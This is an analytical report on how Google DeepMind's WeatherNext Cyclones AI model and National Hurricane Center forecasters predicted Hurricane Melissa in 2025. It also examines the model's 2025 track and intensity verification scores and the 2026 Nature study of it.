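At 11 am on 25 October, just over three days before landfall, Melissa had winds of 60 kt and was barely moving. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), Papin described an unusually wide disagreement among the models about the storm's track over the next day and a half. GDMI and the ECMWF's AI model took the storm west or slightly southwest. The ECMWF's physics model and both versions of HAFS moved it west-northwest, towards Jamaica. Papin discounted the GFS because its forecasts had been too far east since the storm formed.

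Nearly all the other reliable models showed Melissa making landfall in Jamaica within 60 to 72 hours, but their forecasts differed on how fast it would leave. The Google forecasts of the storm's position four days ahead ranged from over Jamaica to northeast of Cuba. Papin moved the early part of the track slightly south, giving weight to the two AI models because they had been the season's best track guidance so far.

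About 40 of the 50 Google forecasts reached Category 5, about as many as in the previous few cycles. Papin wrote that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty" and kept his forecast peak at 135 kt. He still expected Melissa to hit Jamaica as a strong Category 4 hurricane.

The track mattered because the water south of Jamaica was 30 to 31°C and warm far below the surface. A slow storm usually stirs up cooler water, which limits its strength, but the deep warm layer would delay this cooling. If Melissa stayed offshore, it would have two or three days to strengthen. If it drifted towards the island, as HAFS and the ECMWF suggested, the mountains could disrupt it before it reached its peak.

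Papin's forecast was also closer to the Google model than one would think from the 40 members. He described it as closest to the ensemble mean, which can stay below Category 5 even when most members reach it. In an invented example, one member peaks at 150 kt at 48 hours and falls to 120 kt by 60 hours, while another rises from 120 kt to 150 kt over the same period. Both reach Category 5, but their mean is 135 kt at both times, just short of it. An official forecast also gives one wind speed for each time, so it can understate the peak in the same way.

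Holding back added little error to Papin's 48-hour forecast. He predicted 135 kt for the morning of 27 October, and the NHC estimated 140 kt three hours before that time and 145 kt three hours after it. His error was larger for the morning of 28 October, when he expected Melissa to be inland with winds of 115 kt, but it was still offshore and roughly 40 kt stronger. He had said the track was uncertain, and the error in its timing made the wind forecast much too low.

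### The first Category 5 forecast

Papin changed the forecast six hours later, at 5 pm. In *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025), he predicted a peak of 140 kt in 48 hours. Melissa was an 80 kt hurricane at the time, near the top of Category 1.

The Google ensemble had hardly changed, with four-fifths of its members still reaching Category 5, but other evidence had changed. Satellite images showed the beginnings of an eye, and a microwave image showed a ring around the centre that often precedes rapid intensification. The estimated wind had risen by 20 kt. The forecast tracks had also moved closer together, and even the GFS now brought Melissa directly to Jamaica. HAFS-A predicted Category 5 within 48 hours, as both versions of HAFS had done on and off for several days. Papin supported the new forecast by citing both GDMI's record as the season's best intensity guidance and the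 HAFS-A prediction.

According to *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025), the NHC had never before this forecast predicted that a hurricane would reach Category 5 from such a low starting strength. The agency issued it as an official forecast when Melissa was already a hurricane, less than three days before landfall. Papin's forecast two days earlier started from a much weaker storm and predicted a larger increase in strength, but its peak was 125 kt, which is Category 4.

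Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026) correctly gives the starting point as Category 1 near the beginning. Later it mentions the first successful prediction of Category 5 "from such a low initial wind speed" right after describing the model's own forecasts five days ahead, which makes the record sound earlier and more dramatic than it was. It also says that people first identified Melissa as a weak tropical depression, but the NHC's first discussion classified it as a 45 kt tropical storm.

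In the NHC's account, Cangialosi and colleagues wrote that forecasters gave almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall, but the forecast issued that far ahead, on 25 October, predicted Category 5 only offshore. It showed the wind easing to 130 kt, which is Category 4, before the centre reached the coast. Forecasters thought an eyewall replacement was possible, in which a new ring of strong winds forms around the old one and the hurricane usually weakens for a while.

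On the morning of 26 October, after Melissa's winds had increased by 50 kt in 24 hours, Berg's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 20* (2025) still forecast a Category 4 landfall. Papin's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 21* (2025) did the same six hours later, although both versions of HAFS now showed Category 5 shortly before landfall. At 11 pm that day, Pasch's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 23* (2025) became the first official forecast of Category 5 winds at the coast, about 38 hours before landfall.

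Aircraft measurements confirmed Melissa as a Category 5 hurricane at 5 am on 27 October. In *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 24* (2025), Berg and Hagen moved the forecast track over the western Atlantic slightly west, following the latest Google and European forecasts. The change was in the right direction but too small. Melissa made landfall on the Bahamian island of San Salvador at 0200 UTC on 30 October, according to The Watchers' (2026) summary of the NHC's final report. San Salvador lies at about 74.5°W, but interpolating the new forecast puts Melissa near 73.0°W at that hour, and the previous forecast put it slightly farther east.

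Melissa continued to strengthen, with winds rising from 145 kt at 11 am (*Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 25*, 2025) to 150 kt by 5 pm (*Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 26*, 2025). The expected weakening before landfall did not occur. For the 11 am track forecast, Beven blended HCCA, the Google mean and other consensus models.

### Three days or five

Google DeepMind states that the model predicted a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica with 80% confidence five days ahead and nearly 100% three days ahead. The Hurricane Center's forecast discussions suggest that the model reached these levels later. Five days ahead, Papin reported that every Google forecast produced a major hurricane and that many exceeded 125 kt. He first reported that a majority reached Category 5 almost four days ahead. The 80% figure appears in the discussions just over three days ahead, and a count of 48 of 50 forecasts,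 or 96%, appears less than two days ahead.

The NHC's adjusted runs were at least six hours old when forecasters used them, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Papin may also have left out a higher count on 23 October, since a discussion mentions only selected results. But he counted forecasts that reached Category 5 anywhere. Fewer would have been Category 5 at landfall in Jamaica, so the five-day claim requires a stronger signal than those discussions describe. The past forecasts on Weather Lab could show whether the claim is correct.

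The forecast five days ahead, of 125 kt near western Jamaica, still gave enough warning to prepare for a catastrophe. Forecasters repeatedly wrote that Category 4 and Category 5 landfalls would differ little in their effects.

### How much the forecast owed to the model

Local 10 reported that the Google model gave forecasters extra confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts. The forecast discussions support this. Papin described his intensity forecast as close to GDMI's once on 23 October, twice on 24 October and once on the morning of 25 October. Each time, he either forecast an intensity at or near the high end of the guidance or predicted an exceptional rise. Without GDMI, a forecaster who stayed near the consensus would probably have predicted a weaker hurricane.

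The case that the model made the warning possible is weaker. On 23 October, some regional hurricane models were already predicting a stronger storm than Papin forecast. DTOPS supported extreme intensification on 25 October, and HAFS supported the first Category 5 forecast. At 11 pm that evening, in *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 19* (2025), Beven kept the 140 kt peak based on the regional hurricane models alone. Cangialosi and colleagues wrote that forecasters had become more willing to predict such strong storms because of both improvements in the regional models and the arrival of AI ensembles.

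The model's contribution to the track forecasts was clearer. Reinhart ranked GDMI first by a wide margin among the individual models for Melissa's track, and rated it about equal to or slightly better than the official forecast. The NHC's average five-day track error was around 100 n mi, about half its usual size. The official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than all the guidance, including GDMI, out to four days. Forecasters followed GDMI but improved on its intensity forecasts, partly by using aircraft data and satellite images that the model did not receive.

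Hogsett told the National Weather Service that "the AI models" had found Melissa's likely track and intensity very early. His statement describes Google's model better than the ECMWF's. Magnusson and Prates found that the ECMWF's AI ensemble missed the intensification altogether, while some members of its physics ensemble predicted it. After Melissa strengthened, the ECMWF's analyses put its central pressure about 60 millibars too high. Later runs of WeatherNext Cyclones started from these analyses, so they began with a much weaker storm than the real one.

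### Preparation in Jamaica

Jamaica was under a tropical storm watch from Melissa's first advisory, a week before landfall. On 23 October the NHC urged people there to finish their preparations quickly, warning mainly of prolonged rain, flooding and landslides. At 5 am on 25 October it told them to finish that day. The first Category 5 forecast came 12 hours later, when a hurricane warning was already in force, so that forecast cannot have prompted these messages. DeepMind's model could still have influenced the messages through the track and earlier intensity forecasts.

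In an article, Google DeepMind says the NHC's forecasts, supported by WeatherNext Cyclones, HAFS and observations, gave Jamaica's weather service unprecedented lead time and helped officials organize evacuations. It quotes the service's head, Evan Thompson, saying that early evacuation and better preparation save lives, which supports the value of early warnings in general. The article doesn't give the number of people evacuated, make a comparison with an earlier hurricane, or separate the AI model's effect from that of the other guidance.

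Melissa killed 45 people in Jamaica and caused $8.8 billion in damage there, according to Reinhart's preliminary figures. Those totals can't show whether the warning saved lives, because they depend on where the hurricane struck, how strong the buildings were and what people could do with the time they had.

### Storms unlike those in the training data

The forecasts of Melissa may seem to contradict a 2025 study in *PNAS*, *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues. They trained versions of NVIDIA's FourCastNet on ERA5 weather data and removed all Category 3, 4 and 5 storms from one version's training set. That version predicted ordinary global weather about as well as one trained on the full record, but it could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast Category 5 storms accurately.

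WeatherNext Cyclones did not face that test with Melissa, because it had trained on storms of comparable strength. Its training data extended through 2024 and included many Category 5 storms, among them Dorian in 2019 and Otis in 2023. The Watchers gives Melissa's peak as 190 mph (about 165 kt), which was exceptional for the Atlantic but below the 185 kt that Hurricane Patricia reached in the eastern Pacific in 2015. Even with such examples, predicting a rare kind of storm from a weak start is difficult.

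In the *PNAS* study, the team also tried removing strong storms from the training data in only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. FourCastNet still kept some ability to forecast Category 5 storms in that region, apparently by learning from storms elsewhere. This may help a model trained on cyclones worldwide forecast a hurricane with few Atlantic precedents, but the result is less reassuring for a storm stronger than any on record.

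A fair test would be to retrain WeatherNext Cyclones without the strongest storms and then run it on Melissa. The *PNAS* results don't show that the retrained model would fail, because FourCastNet has a different design and did not train directly on best-track winds. But the retrained model would lack the training examples that were similar to Melissa.

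## How accurate the model was in 2025

In the 2025 season, WeatherNext Cyclones predicted storm tracks more accurately than any other single model in the NHC's main comparison and, at most lead times, more accurately than the NHC's own forecasters. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the NHC's official forecasts in the Atlantic but less accurate in the eastern North Pacific.

The two tables below give average errors from the verification report that Cangialosi and colleagues completed on 30 March 2026. Track errors are in nautical miles (n mi) and intensity errors are in knots (kt). The figures come from the report's homogeneous comparisons, in which the NHC graded every model on the same forecasts, and "Cases" is the number of those forecasts. GDMI is the adjusted Google ensemble mean, and HCCA is the weighted consensus.

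### Track

**Atlantic, 2025**

| Forecast | Cases | Official | GDMI | ECMWF | GFS | HAFS-A | HCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track, 24 h | 170 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 37.8 | 46.0 | 45.1 | 31.3 |
| Track, 48 h | 135 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 65.2 | 78.9 | 71.9 | 52.5 |
| Track, 72 h | 103 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 102.7 | 128.6 | 107.1 | 87.4 |
| Track, 96 h | 78 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 126.2 | 221.3 | 145.3 | 118.4 |
| Track, 120 h | 59 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 | 362.3 | 180.2 | 162.4 |
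| Intensity, 24 h | 174 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 14.8 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| Intensity, 48 h | 137 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 24.3 | 20.2 | 15.5 | 14.9 |
| Intensity, 72 h | 104 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 16.2 | 17.7 |
| Intensity, 96 h | 78 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 32.2 | 30.5 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Intensity, 120 h | 59 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 35.3 | 32.2 | 21.8 | 21.3 |

Three days ahead, GDMI missed Atlantic storms by an average of 66.5 n mi and the official forecast missed by 81.4. The baseline, CLIPER5, missed by 293.5 n mi on the same forecasts, which gives these skill values:

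GDMI: 100 × (293.5 − 66.5) / 293.5 = 77%

Official forecast: 100 × (293.5 − 81.4) / 293.5 = 72%

From 24 to 72 hours, GDMI's errors were 15 to 18% smaller than those of the official NHC forecasts. The official errors at those lead times were only 5 to 9% smaller than their average for the previous five years. At 12 hours, GDMI's error was 19.6 n mi and the NHC's was 20.4. Cangialosi and colleagues wrote that GDMI "slightly outperformed" the NHC from 12 to 72 hours, which is a fair description of the 12-hour forecasts but understates the difference at longer lead times. They may have chosen the mild wording because they were looking at skill instead of error. Skill is measured against a baseline so inaccurate that an 18% difference in error becomes a difference of just five points in skill.

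GDMI's 72-hour forecast was about as accurate as the official 63-hour forecast or the ECMWF model's 49-hour forecast, based on interpolation between the lead times in the report.

This advantage had nearly gone by 96 hours. At 120 hours GDMI was slightly behind the official forecast, and HCCA was better than both.

**Eastern North Pacific, 2025**

| Forecast | Cases | Official | GDMI | ECMWF | GFS | HAFS-A | HCCA |
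|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track, 24 h | 157 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 35.1 | 30.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| Track, 48 h | 116 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 54.0 | 54.5 | 57.1 | 43.2 |
| Track, 72 h | 87 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 71.0 | 78.2 | 85.4 | 57.3 |
| Track, 96 h | 66 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 99.8 | 119.0 | 119.6 | 81.5 |
| Track, 120 h | 49 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 136.1 | 159.1 | 163.1 | 121.3 |
| Intensity, 24 h | 157 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 7.2 |
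| Intensity, 48 h | 116 | 10.3 | 11.5 | 18.6 | 15.3 | 12.6 | 10.6 |
| Intensity, 72 h | 87 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 20.3 | 17.1 | 13.8 | 11.3 |
| Intensity, 96 h | 66 | 14.5 | 15.9 | 24.9 | 19.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 |
| Intensity, 120 h | 49 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 14.1 |

In the eastern North Pacific, the pattern was reversed. GDMI and the official forecast were equally accurate at 24 hours, but GDMI was more accurate at longer lead times, with an error 27% smaller at 96 hours and 22% smaller at 120. The official forecasts themselves set accuracy records for the region at every lead time from 24 to 120 hours.

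The model's lead was largest in forecasts one to three days ahead in one ocean and four to five days ahead in the other, probably because a few long-lived storms shaped the results in each. Nothing known about the model's design explains the difference.

When Google launched the model, it said that in pre-season tests the model's five-day forecasts had beaten the ECMWF's ensemble by 76 n mi, or about a day and a half. In 2025 GDMI beat the ECMWF's single forecast at five days by 49 n mi, or about 34 hours, in the eastern North Pacific, but by only 1 n mi in the Atlantic. These comparisons aren't equivalent, because the NHC graded adjusted runs and used a different ECMWF forecast. But a single forecast is usually easier to beat at five days than an ensemble mean, so the Atlantic result was well short of what the tests had suggested.

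At 48 hours, the model's average error was within the NHC's 2025 Atlantic target for track but not for intensity. Under a federal law on agency performance, the NHC aimed for an average track error of 52 n mi. It narrowly missed, with an error of 53.4 n mi on 148 forecasts. GDMI's error was 41.4 n mi on the 135 forecasts in the model comparison. The intensity target was 10 kt, compared with errors of 13.7 kt for the official forecasts and 12.3 kt for GDMI.

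### Intensity

GDMI and the official forecast were about equally accurate for Atlantic intensity. GDMI had the smaller error at 36, 48 and 60 hours, the two tied at 72 hours, and the official forecast had the smaller error at the other four lead times. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) overstated this result when it reported that the model beat the official intensity forecast at most lead times.

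The gap between GDMI and the official forecast was proportionally largest at 12 hours, when GDMI's error was 7.1 kt and the official forecast's was 6.1 kt. Forecasters probably have their greatest advantage at that range because they can see from aircraft and satellite data that a storm has started to strengthen, while the adjustment to GDMI corrects only its value for the storm's current wind speed.

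The model matched the forecasters despite its coarse 28 km grid. Its 48-hour error was half that of the ECMWF's physics model, which has a finer grid and starts from the same kind of analysis. It also had a smaller error than HAFS-A (15.5 kt) and HWRF (18.8 kt), which have grids of 2 km or less.

According to Local 10, an analysis by Franklin and DeMaria covering both oceans found that the ECMWF's AI model predicted tracks better than the official forecast but had no skill at predicting intensity. That model was trained on coarse reanalysis data, without the storm records that Google used. The contrast with Google's model fits the results of Google's ablations.

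In the eastern North Pacific, GDMI's intensity errors were 8 to 27% larger than the forecasters' at every lead time. GDMI was the best single model out to 48 hours, but regional hurricane models were more accurate after that. At 120 hours, HAFS-A's error was 12.0 kt and GDMI's was 16.7 kt.

HAFS-A's average error in predicting a storm's strength was higher at 72 hours (13.8 kt) than at 120 hours. This probably reflects a change in the sample rather than greater skill at longer range. Only 49 forecasts remained at 120 hours, all for storms that lasted at least five days, and their winds may have been easier to predict at that range.

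CIRA's *New Publication* (2026) described GDMI's Pacific intensity forecasts as comparable to those of IVCN, the equal-weight consensus. They were comparable from 24 to 48 hours, and both had an error of 11.5 kt at 48 hours. By 120 hours, IVCN was clearly more accurate, with an error of 14.3 kt.

### Rapid intensification

Average errors can hide the cases that worry forecasters most, because only about a tenth of the season's Atlantic forecasts involved rapid intensification. For these cases the NHC uses a different score, the critical success index:

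index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

If 20 episodes occur and a model predicts 15, of which 10 happen, it has 10 hits, 10 misses and 5 false alarms. Its index is therefore 10/25, or 0.4, while a perfect model would score 1. The index excludes the many times a model correctly predicts that no episode will occur, which would otherwise make every model look good.

The March report pools these scores across the 2023 to 2025 seasons. The pooled results don't cover GDMI, which had no real-time record before 2025. In an earlier preview, based partly on preliminary data, Cangialosi and colleagues plotted scores for the 2025 Atlantic season alone, including GDMI's. The official forecast had a higher index than any of the models and predicted a larger share of the episodes. GDMI did about as well as HWRF.

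Google's model, GDMI, was no better than HWRF at predicting rapid intensification, even though HWRF's 24-hour intensity error over the season was 12.5 kt, a third larger than GDMI's. Averaging the ensemble may be part of the reason. If 25 of the 50 forecasts show the wind rising by 45 kt in a day and the other 25 show a rise of 5 kt, the mean rise is 25 kt. That is below the 30 kt threshold for rapid intensification, so it counts as a miss if the storm does intensify rapidly, even though the ensemble implied a 50% chance of it.

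DeMaria instead graded the probabilities from the whole ensemble, using a measure based on the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower Brier scores are better. A 70% forecast of rapid intensification scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Local 10 reported that, across both oceans, the Google ensemble was the best model for predicting rapid intensification two to three days ahead but did poorly at short lead times. Google replaced its tracker in September, which may have affected the scores.

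DeMaria's result fits the forecasts of Melissa. The ensemble gave an early signal that the storm would strengthen, and forecasters relied on observations to judge when this had begun.

In *What the Models Do and What they Don’t Do*, Cangialosi wrote that the NHC beat "just about all" of the models on the Atlantic's rapid intensification cases in 2025. This was a little more cautious than the preview's description of the official forecast's lead.

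### Did the official forecast beat every model?

The NHC's own tables show that the official forecast was not more accurate than every individual model in 2025, although Hogsett told the National Weather Service that it is the most skillful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast".

The tables contain 32 comparisons, covering track and intensity at eight lead times in two oceans. The official forecast was more accurate than every individual model in 12 of them, nine of which were for intensity, and tied with GDMI in one. In the other 19, at least one model was more accurate than the official forecast. GDMI was more accurate in 16 of these, and only regional hurricane models were in the remaining three.

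Hogsett's statement is better supported by data from several seasons. In the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025, the ECMWF model was the best single model in the NHC's comparison, and its skill was about 5% lower than the official forecast's at most lead times, but that comparison leaves out GDMI. In its preview, the NHC had already acknowledged that "a few experimental models" had smaller track errors than the official forecast at some lead times.

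Cangialosi similarly said that the NHC has been the best guidance for accuracy and consistency in five-day Atlantic track forecasts since 2001. He added that the best model often changes from one season to the next. In 2025 the official five-day forecast beat GDMI but not HCCA.

A forecast is consistent if it changes little from one cycle to the next. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the official track forecasts for around four and five days ahead were more consistent than those of the GFS, the ECMWF, the UK Met Office model and two consensus aids. These results again pool 2023 to 2025 and leave out GDMI, so they can't show whether the official forecast was more consistent than the Google model.

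During Hurricane Melissa in 2025, GDMI's forecast jumped from one side of the range of model forecasts to the other in a single day. GDMI's forecasts also jumped around as Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, while the official track moved gradually east. GDMI had the smallest track errors overall for Lowell, but in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), Franklin judged that the official forecast had found the right track sooner.

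Forecasters give up some accuracy for this steadiness, as they did with Imelda. Their partial corrections would look good on a measure of consistency.

### Limits of the comparison

Forecasters looked at GDMI before issuing the official forecast, so the two were not independent. Without GDMI, the forecasters' track errors would probably have been larger, and its lead over them might have been bigger than the tables show. The official forecast's near tie on Atlantic intensity may also be partly due to GDMI.

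It is hard to tell how much GDMI improved the official forecast. In 2025, its 72-hour error in the Atlantic was 18% smaller than that of TVCA, the equal-weight consensus, whereas the two had about the same skill over 2023 to 2025 as a whole. Access to GDMI could explain that year's smaller error. But forecasters could also give the GFS less weight once they saw how badly it was doing, which an equal-weight average cannot do.

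The sample was small, especially at long range. At 120 hours in the Atlantic, the official forecast's average error was 4.6 n mi smaller than GDMI's over 59 forecasts. That adds up to about 270 n mi, which one very bad forecast could account for. At 72 hours, GDMI's average error was 14.9 n mi smaller over 103 forecasts, or about 1,500 n mi in total, so that lead is much less likely to depend on one or two forecasts. It could still depend on one or two storms, because the comparison covers at most 11.

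Forecast errors within a season also tend to be similar. In 2025, the official five-day forecasts placed Atlantic storms an average of 120 n mi too far to the east-northeast, and the average error regardless of direction was 162 n mi. Over the previous five years, errors in different directions mostly cancelled out, leaving an average displacement of only 11 n mi. When most errors are in the same direction, 60 forecasts provide much less information than 60 independent tests would.

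The NHC's tables give no margins of error. GraphCast's track lead of up to 13% over the ECMWF model was not statistically significant, even in the much larger sample that DeMaria and colleagues used. GDMI's lead of 15 to 18% over the official forecast could therefore be partly luck, although it led the ECMWF model by 30 to 39% from 24 to 72 hours. Results also varied from storm to storm. The ECMWF model's three-day forecasts for Gabrielle were better than GDMI's, and the California broadcaster KION reported that Franklin also found GDMI's performance uneven.

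GDMI's absence for the season's first storms seems to have done little to make the comparison easier. At 72 hours in the Atlantic, CLIPER5's average error was almost the same with and without the missing forecasts. In the Pacific, the intensity baseline had slightly larger errors on the remaining forecasts than over the full season (11.7 kt against 11.3 kt at 24 hours). The most important storm missing from the comparison was Erick, a hard test of forecasting rapid intensification.

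As an ensemble mean, GDMI also had an advantage over the single runs of the GFS, ECMWF and HAFS models. The NHC's track tables offer one way to judge how much this matters, because they include the mean of the GFS's own ensemble:

| Average track error, n mi | GFS single run | GFS ensemble mean | GDMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 72 h | 128.6 | 100.4 | 66.5 |
| Atlantic, 120 h | 362.3 | 192.3 | 173.1 |
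| Eastern North Pacific, 72 h | 78.2 | 77.3 | 45.3 |
| Eastern North Pacific, 120 h | 159.1 | 165.2 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, the GFS ensemble mean's error was 22% smaller than the single GFS run's at three days and 47% smaller at five. In the Pacific, averaging made almost no difference at three days and slightly increased the error at five. GDMI was more accurate than the GFS ensemble mean in all four cases, so averaging alone can't explain its results. If averaging had reduced the ECMWF model's three-day Atlantic error by the same 22%, that error would have fallen from 102.7 to about 80 n mi, still well above GDMI's. The Atlantic five-day result is less certain, because even a small benefit from averaging would have made the ECMWF model more accurate than GDMI.

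### The preliminary scores

The model's reputation was largely established before the NHC finished its best tracks. In late August, Franklin's first scores for Hurricane Erin put the model ahead on both track and intensity for the first three days, Local 10 reported. By the end of the season, Franklin had told Michigan Public that the model was "the best guidance we saw this year".

Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, posted a separate analysis of all 13 Atlantic storms on 31 October. According to TechSpot (2025), he found average five-day track errors of 165 n mi for the Google model and 360 n mi for the GFS. The NHC's final figures were close to these, at 173.1 and 362.3 n mi, even though the best tracks and the set of forecasts had changed.

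Semafor's *Google weather AI’s ‘gobsmacking’ hurricane forecasts* (2025) reported in early November that the Google model was the best of 11 and had beaten the official forecast, and that the US model was the worst. In the final Atlantic track results, the Google model (GDMI) was still the best single model at every lead time, but it was less accurate than the official forecast at five days. The US model (GFS) had the largest error only at four and five days. At shorter lead times, the Canadian global model or one of the regional hurricane models did worse.

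The final figures don't support Franklin's preliminary ranking for Pacific intensity, which Local 10 reported. HCCA had smaller errors there than the Google model, GDMI, at all eight lead times. GDMI compares better when the two oceans are combined. Its average 48-hour intensity error, weighted by the number of forecasts, is 11.9 kt, compared with 11.8 kt for the official forecast and 12.4 kt for the best consensus, a corrected one called NNIC. But on the same calculation, HCCA had a smaller error than GDMI at 24 hours, and NNIC had a slightly smaller one at 72 hours.

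McNoldy, unlike Franklin and DeMaria, did not co-write the *Nature* study by Alet and colleagues. His track figures were still similar, which is some reassurance that the early scores didn't depend on who calculated them.

### The GFS's bad year

Many reports compared Google's model (GDMI) with the GFS, which made GDMI's lead look unusually large. GDMI's five-day Atlantic track error was less than half the GFS's but almost identical to the ECMWF model's. McNoldy found that the adjusted GFS's five-day error was its highest in 20 years.

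Some people blamed the GFS's poor performance on gaps in weather observations after government cuts in 2025. Local 10 doubted this because missing data should have hurt other physics models too. The ECMWF model had no comparable drop in accuracy. The GFS also did reasonably well in the eastern North Pacific, where it was the most accurate single physics model for track forecasts out to 36 hours. Missing observations could still have affected one region or model more than another, but nobody has shown that they did.

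The GFS's average five-day track error for Hurricane Melissa was about 500 miles (roughly 430 n mi). According to Local 10, NOAA's Environmental Modeling Center, which develops the GFS, found that this one storm raised the model's Atlantic track errors by roughly 20 to 30% in forecasts four to seven days ahead.

If that range applies to the NHC's figure, the GFS's five-day error without Melissa would have been about 280 to 300 n mi instead of 362. This estimate is rough because the NHC may have graded a different set of forecasts. It is still far above the ECMWF's 174.5 n mi, so Melissa can't account for most of the gap between the two models.

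The GFS ensemble mean had a five-day error of 192.3 n mi, close to the ECMWF model's, although the ensemble comes from the same forecasting system as the single GFS run. The system could evidently produce much better tracks than the single run did. This makes a general shortage of observations a less convincing explanation for the single run's errors, though it does not show what caused them.

In April 2026, *Public Information Statement 26-29* (Yang, 2026) proposed replacing version 16 of the GFS with version 17. NOAA reported that the new version forecast cyclone tracks more accurately, but that doesn't explain why version 16 did so much worse in 2025 than in earlier years.

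## What the 2026 Nature study took from the season

In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, published in *Nature* on 6 August 2026, Alet and colleagues reported that WeatherNext Cyclones can forecast about a day further ahead than earlier models with the same accuracy. That result is based on storms from 2023 and 2024. The 2025 season appears only in a supplementary evaluation the team added after the first round of peer review.

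### The test on storms from 2023 and 2024

The team simulated having the model in service in 2023 and 2024. They trained it on data up to the end of 2022 and tested it on the storms of 2023. They then retrained it with 2023 included, tested that version on the storms of 2024, and pooled the scores. The training was otherwise the same for both versions.

The test storms were not in the network's training data, so it could not have scored well by memorising them. A test can still overstate a model's accuracy if researchers try several designs and keep the one that does best on the test storms. According to the *Peer Review File*, the team froze its training procedure for these tests, which limits that risk. But the tracker used for the main results dates from September 2025, after both test seasons had ended.

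The study used best tracks from the NHC, and from the Joint Typhoon Warning Center for the rest of the world, both to train the model and to score the forecasts. The team took the HAFS forecasts from the NHC's files, where they had already been adjusted to the current storm, and followed the NHC's rules for scoring.

Training and testing a model on records from the same agencies is normal practice when the years are different. It still gives the model an advantage over a physics model, because the trained model can learn the analysts' habits along with the weather. If analysts tended to rate a certain kind of storm 5 kt too strong, the trained model would learn to add the 5 kt, and a physics model that predicted the true wind would score worse. This does not hurt NHC forecasters, whose own forecasts are scored against the same best tracks. It matters more to agencies that measure wind differently.

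One referee asked the authors to discuss their reliance on US values. They replied that several agencies had raised the same point, and they added a clarification to the paper. They had also trained the model to predict a second wind speed, converted from the records of agencies in China, India, Réunion and Australia, but they did not evaluate those predictions.

The grading rule greatly affected how many forecasts of storm size the team could grade. Most storms have no 64 kt winds, so the radius of those winds is zero. The team could grade 743 one-day forecasts of that radius if it counted the zeros, but 247 if it followed the NHC's rule and graded only storms that had such winds. The authors told the referees that they had chosen the NHC's rule before seeing the results, and that the model was ahead at nearly every lead time under both rules.

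### An extra day

Google DeepMind summed up the result by saying the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. It put the average gain at more than 24 hours for track, intensity and storm size.

In the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific, Alet and colleagues compared WeatherNext Cyclones with seven physics-based systems: ECMWF's single forecast and its ensemble (ENS), the GFS ensemble, both versions of HAFS, HWRF and HMON. It had the smallest track error at every lead time and the smallest intensity error at almost every one. It also predicted general weather better than ENS. Across the variables compared for 2023, its forecasts were on average as accurate as ENS forecasts with lead times 26 hours shorter.

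The model's lead over HAFS on intensity was less uniform than its lead over ENS. HAFS was more accurate in a fair number of places, with no clear pattern by ocean or distance from land. After a referee asked whether the advantage depended on storm strength, the authors checked forecasts one, three and five days ahead and found no significant correlation, but they left this analysis out of the paper. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a storm's location or strength which of the two models to trust.

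The study provides less evidence for forecasts at longer lead times. The model forecasts 15 days ahead, but a referee pointed out that the draft had few results beyond five days. The authors replied that few cyclones last more than a week. They tested individual storm forecasts to about a week, wind and track probabilities to 10 days, and general weather forecasts to the full 15.

### The decade of progress

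Alet and colleagues also compared the model's gain with the pace of earlier improvement. They measured how many hours ahead each system could forecast before its average error reached a fixed level. They used this measure to compare an older system's progress over ten years with WeatherNext Cyclones' lead over that system in 2023 and 2024.

| | Track | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Older system | ECMWF ensemble mean, worldwide | HWRF, Atlantic and eastern North Pacific |
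| Periods compared | 2005–2014 and 2015–2024 | 2009–2014 and 2019–2024 |
| Fixed level of error | 300 km | 15 kt |
| Older system's gain in ten years | 22 h | 31 h |
| WeatherNext Cyclones' lead, 2023–24 | 27 h | 40 h |

At the rate the older systems improved, a 27-hour gain in track forecasts would take about 12 years and a 40-hour gain in intensity forecasts about 13, so "a decade" is a fair summary of these figures.

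The track figure is more reliable than the intensity figure because it compares one ensemble mean with another. The intensity figure compares an ensemble mean with HWRF's single forecast, so some of the 40 hours probably comes from averaging 50 forecasts rather than from a better model. Newer regional models have superseded HWRF, but the team had a good reason to choose it, because no other regional hurricane model has run continuously for so long. HWRF was also still among the best individual models for Atlantic intensity in the NHC's scores for 2023 to 2025.

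Each figure also depends on the chosen level of error. An error of 300 km (162 n mi) equals the average error of the NHC's official five-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025. The 27-hour figure therefore applies to forecasts several days ahead, not to the one- and two-day forecasts that matter most for coastal warnings. It is also smaller than the day and a half that Google announced before the 2025 season, when it tested five-day forecasts in two oceans rather than worldwide.

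The model made this progress with the help of physics models. It learned from ECMWF's analyses and starts each forecast from one, so it benefits from the same improvements in observations and physics that helped ENS. The authors acknowledge this. Their calculation measures what the AI model added to that decade of work, not the progress AI could have made alone.

### How the 2025 season came in

The referees had not asked for results from 2025. The authors told them they had added the season "to strengthen the operational angle highlighted by the editor".

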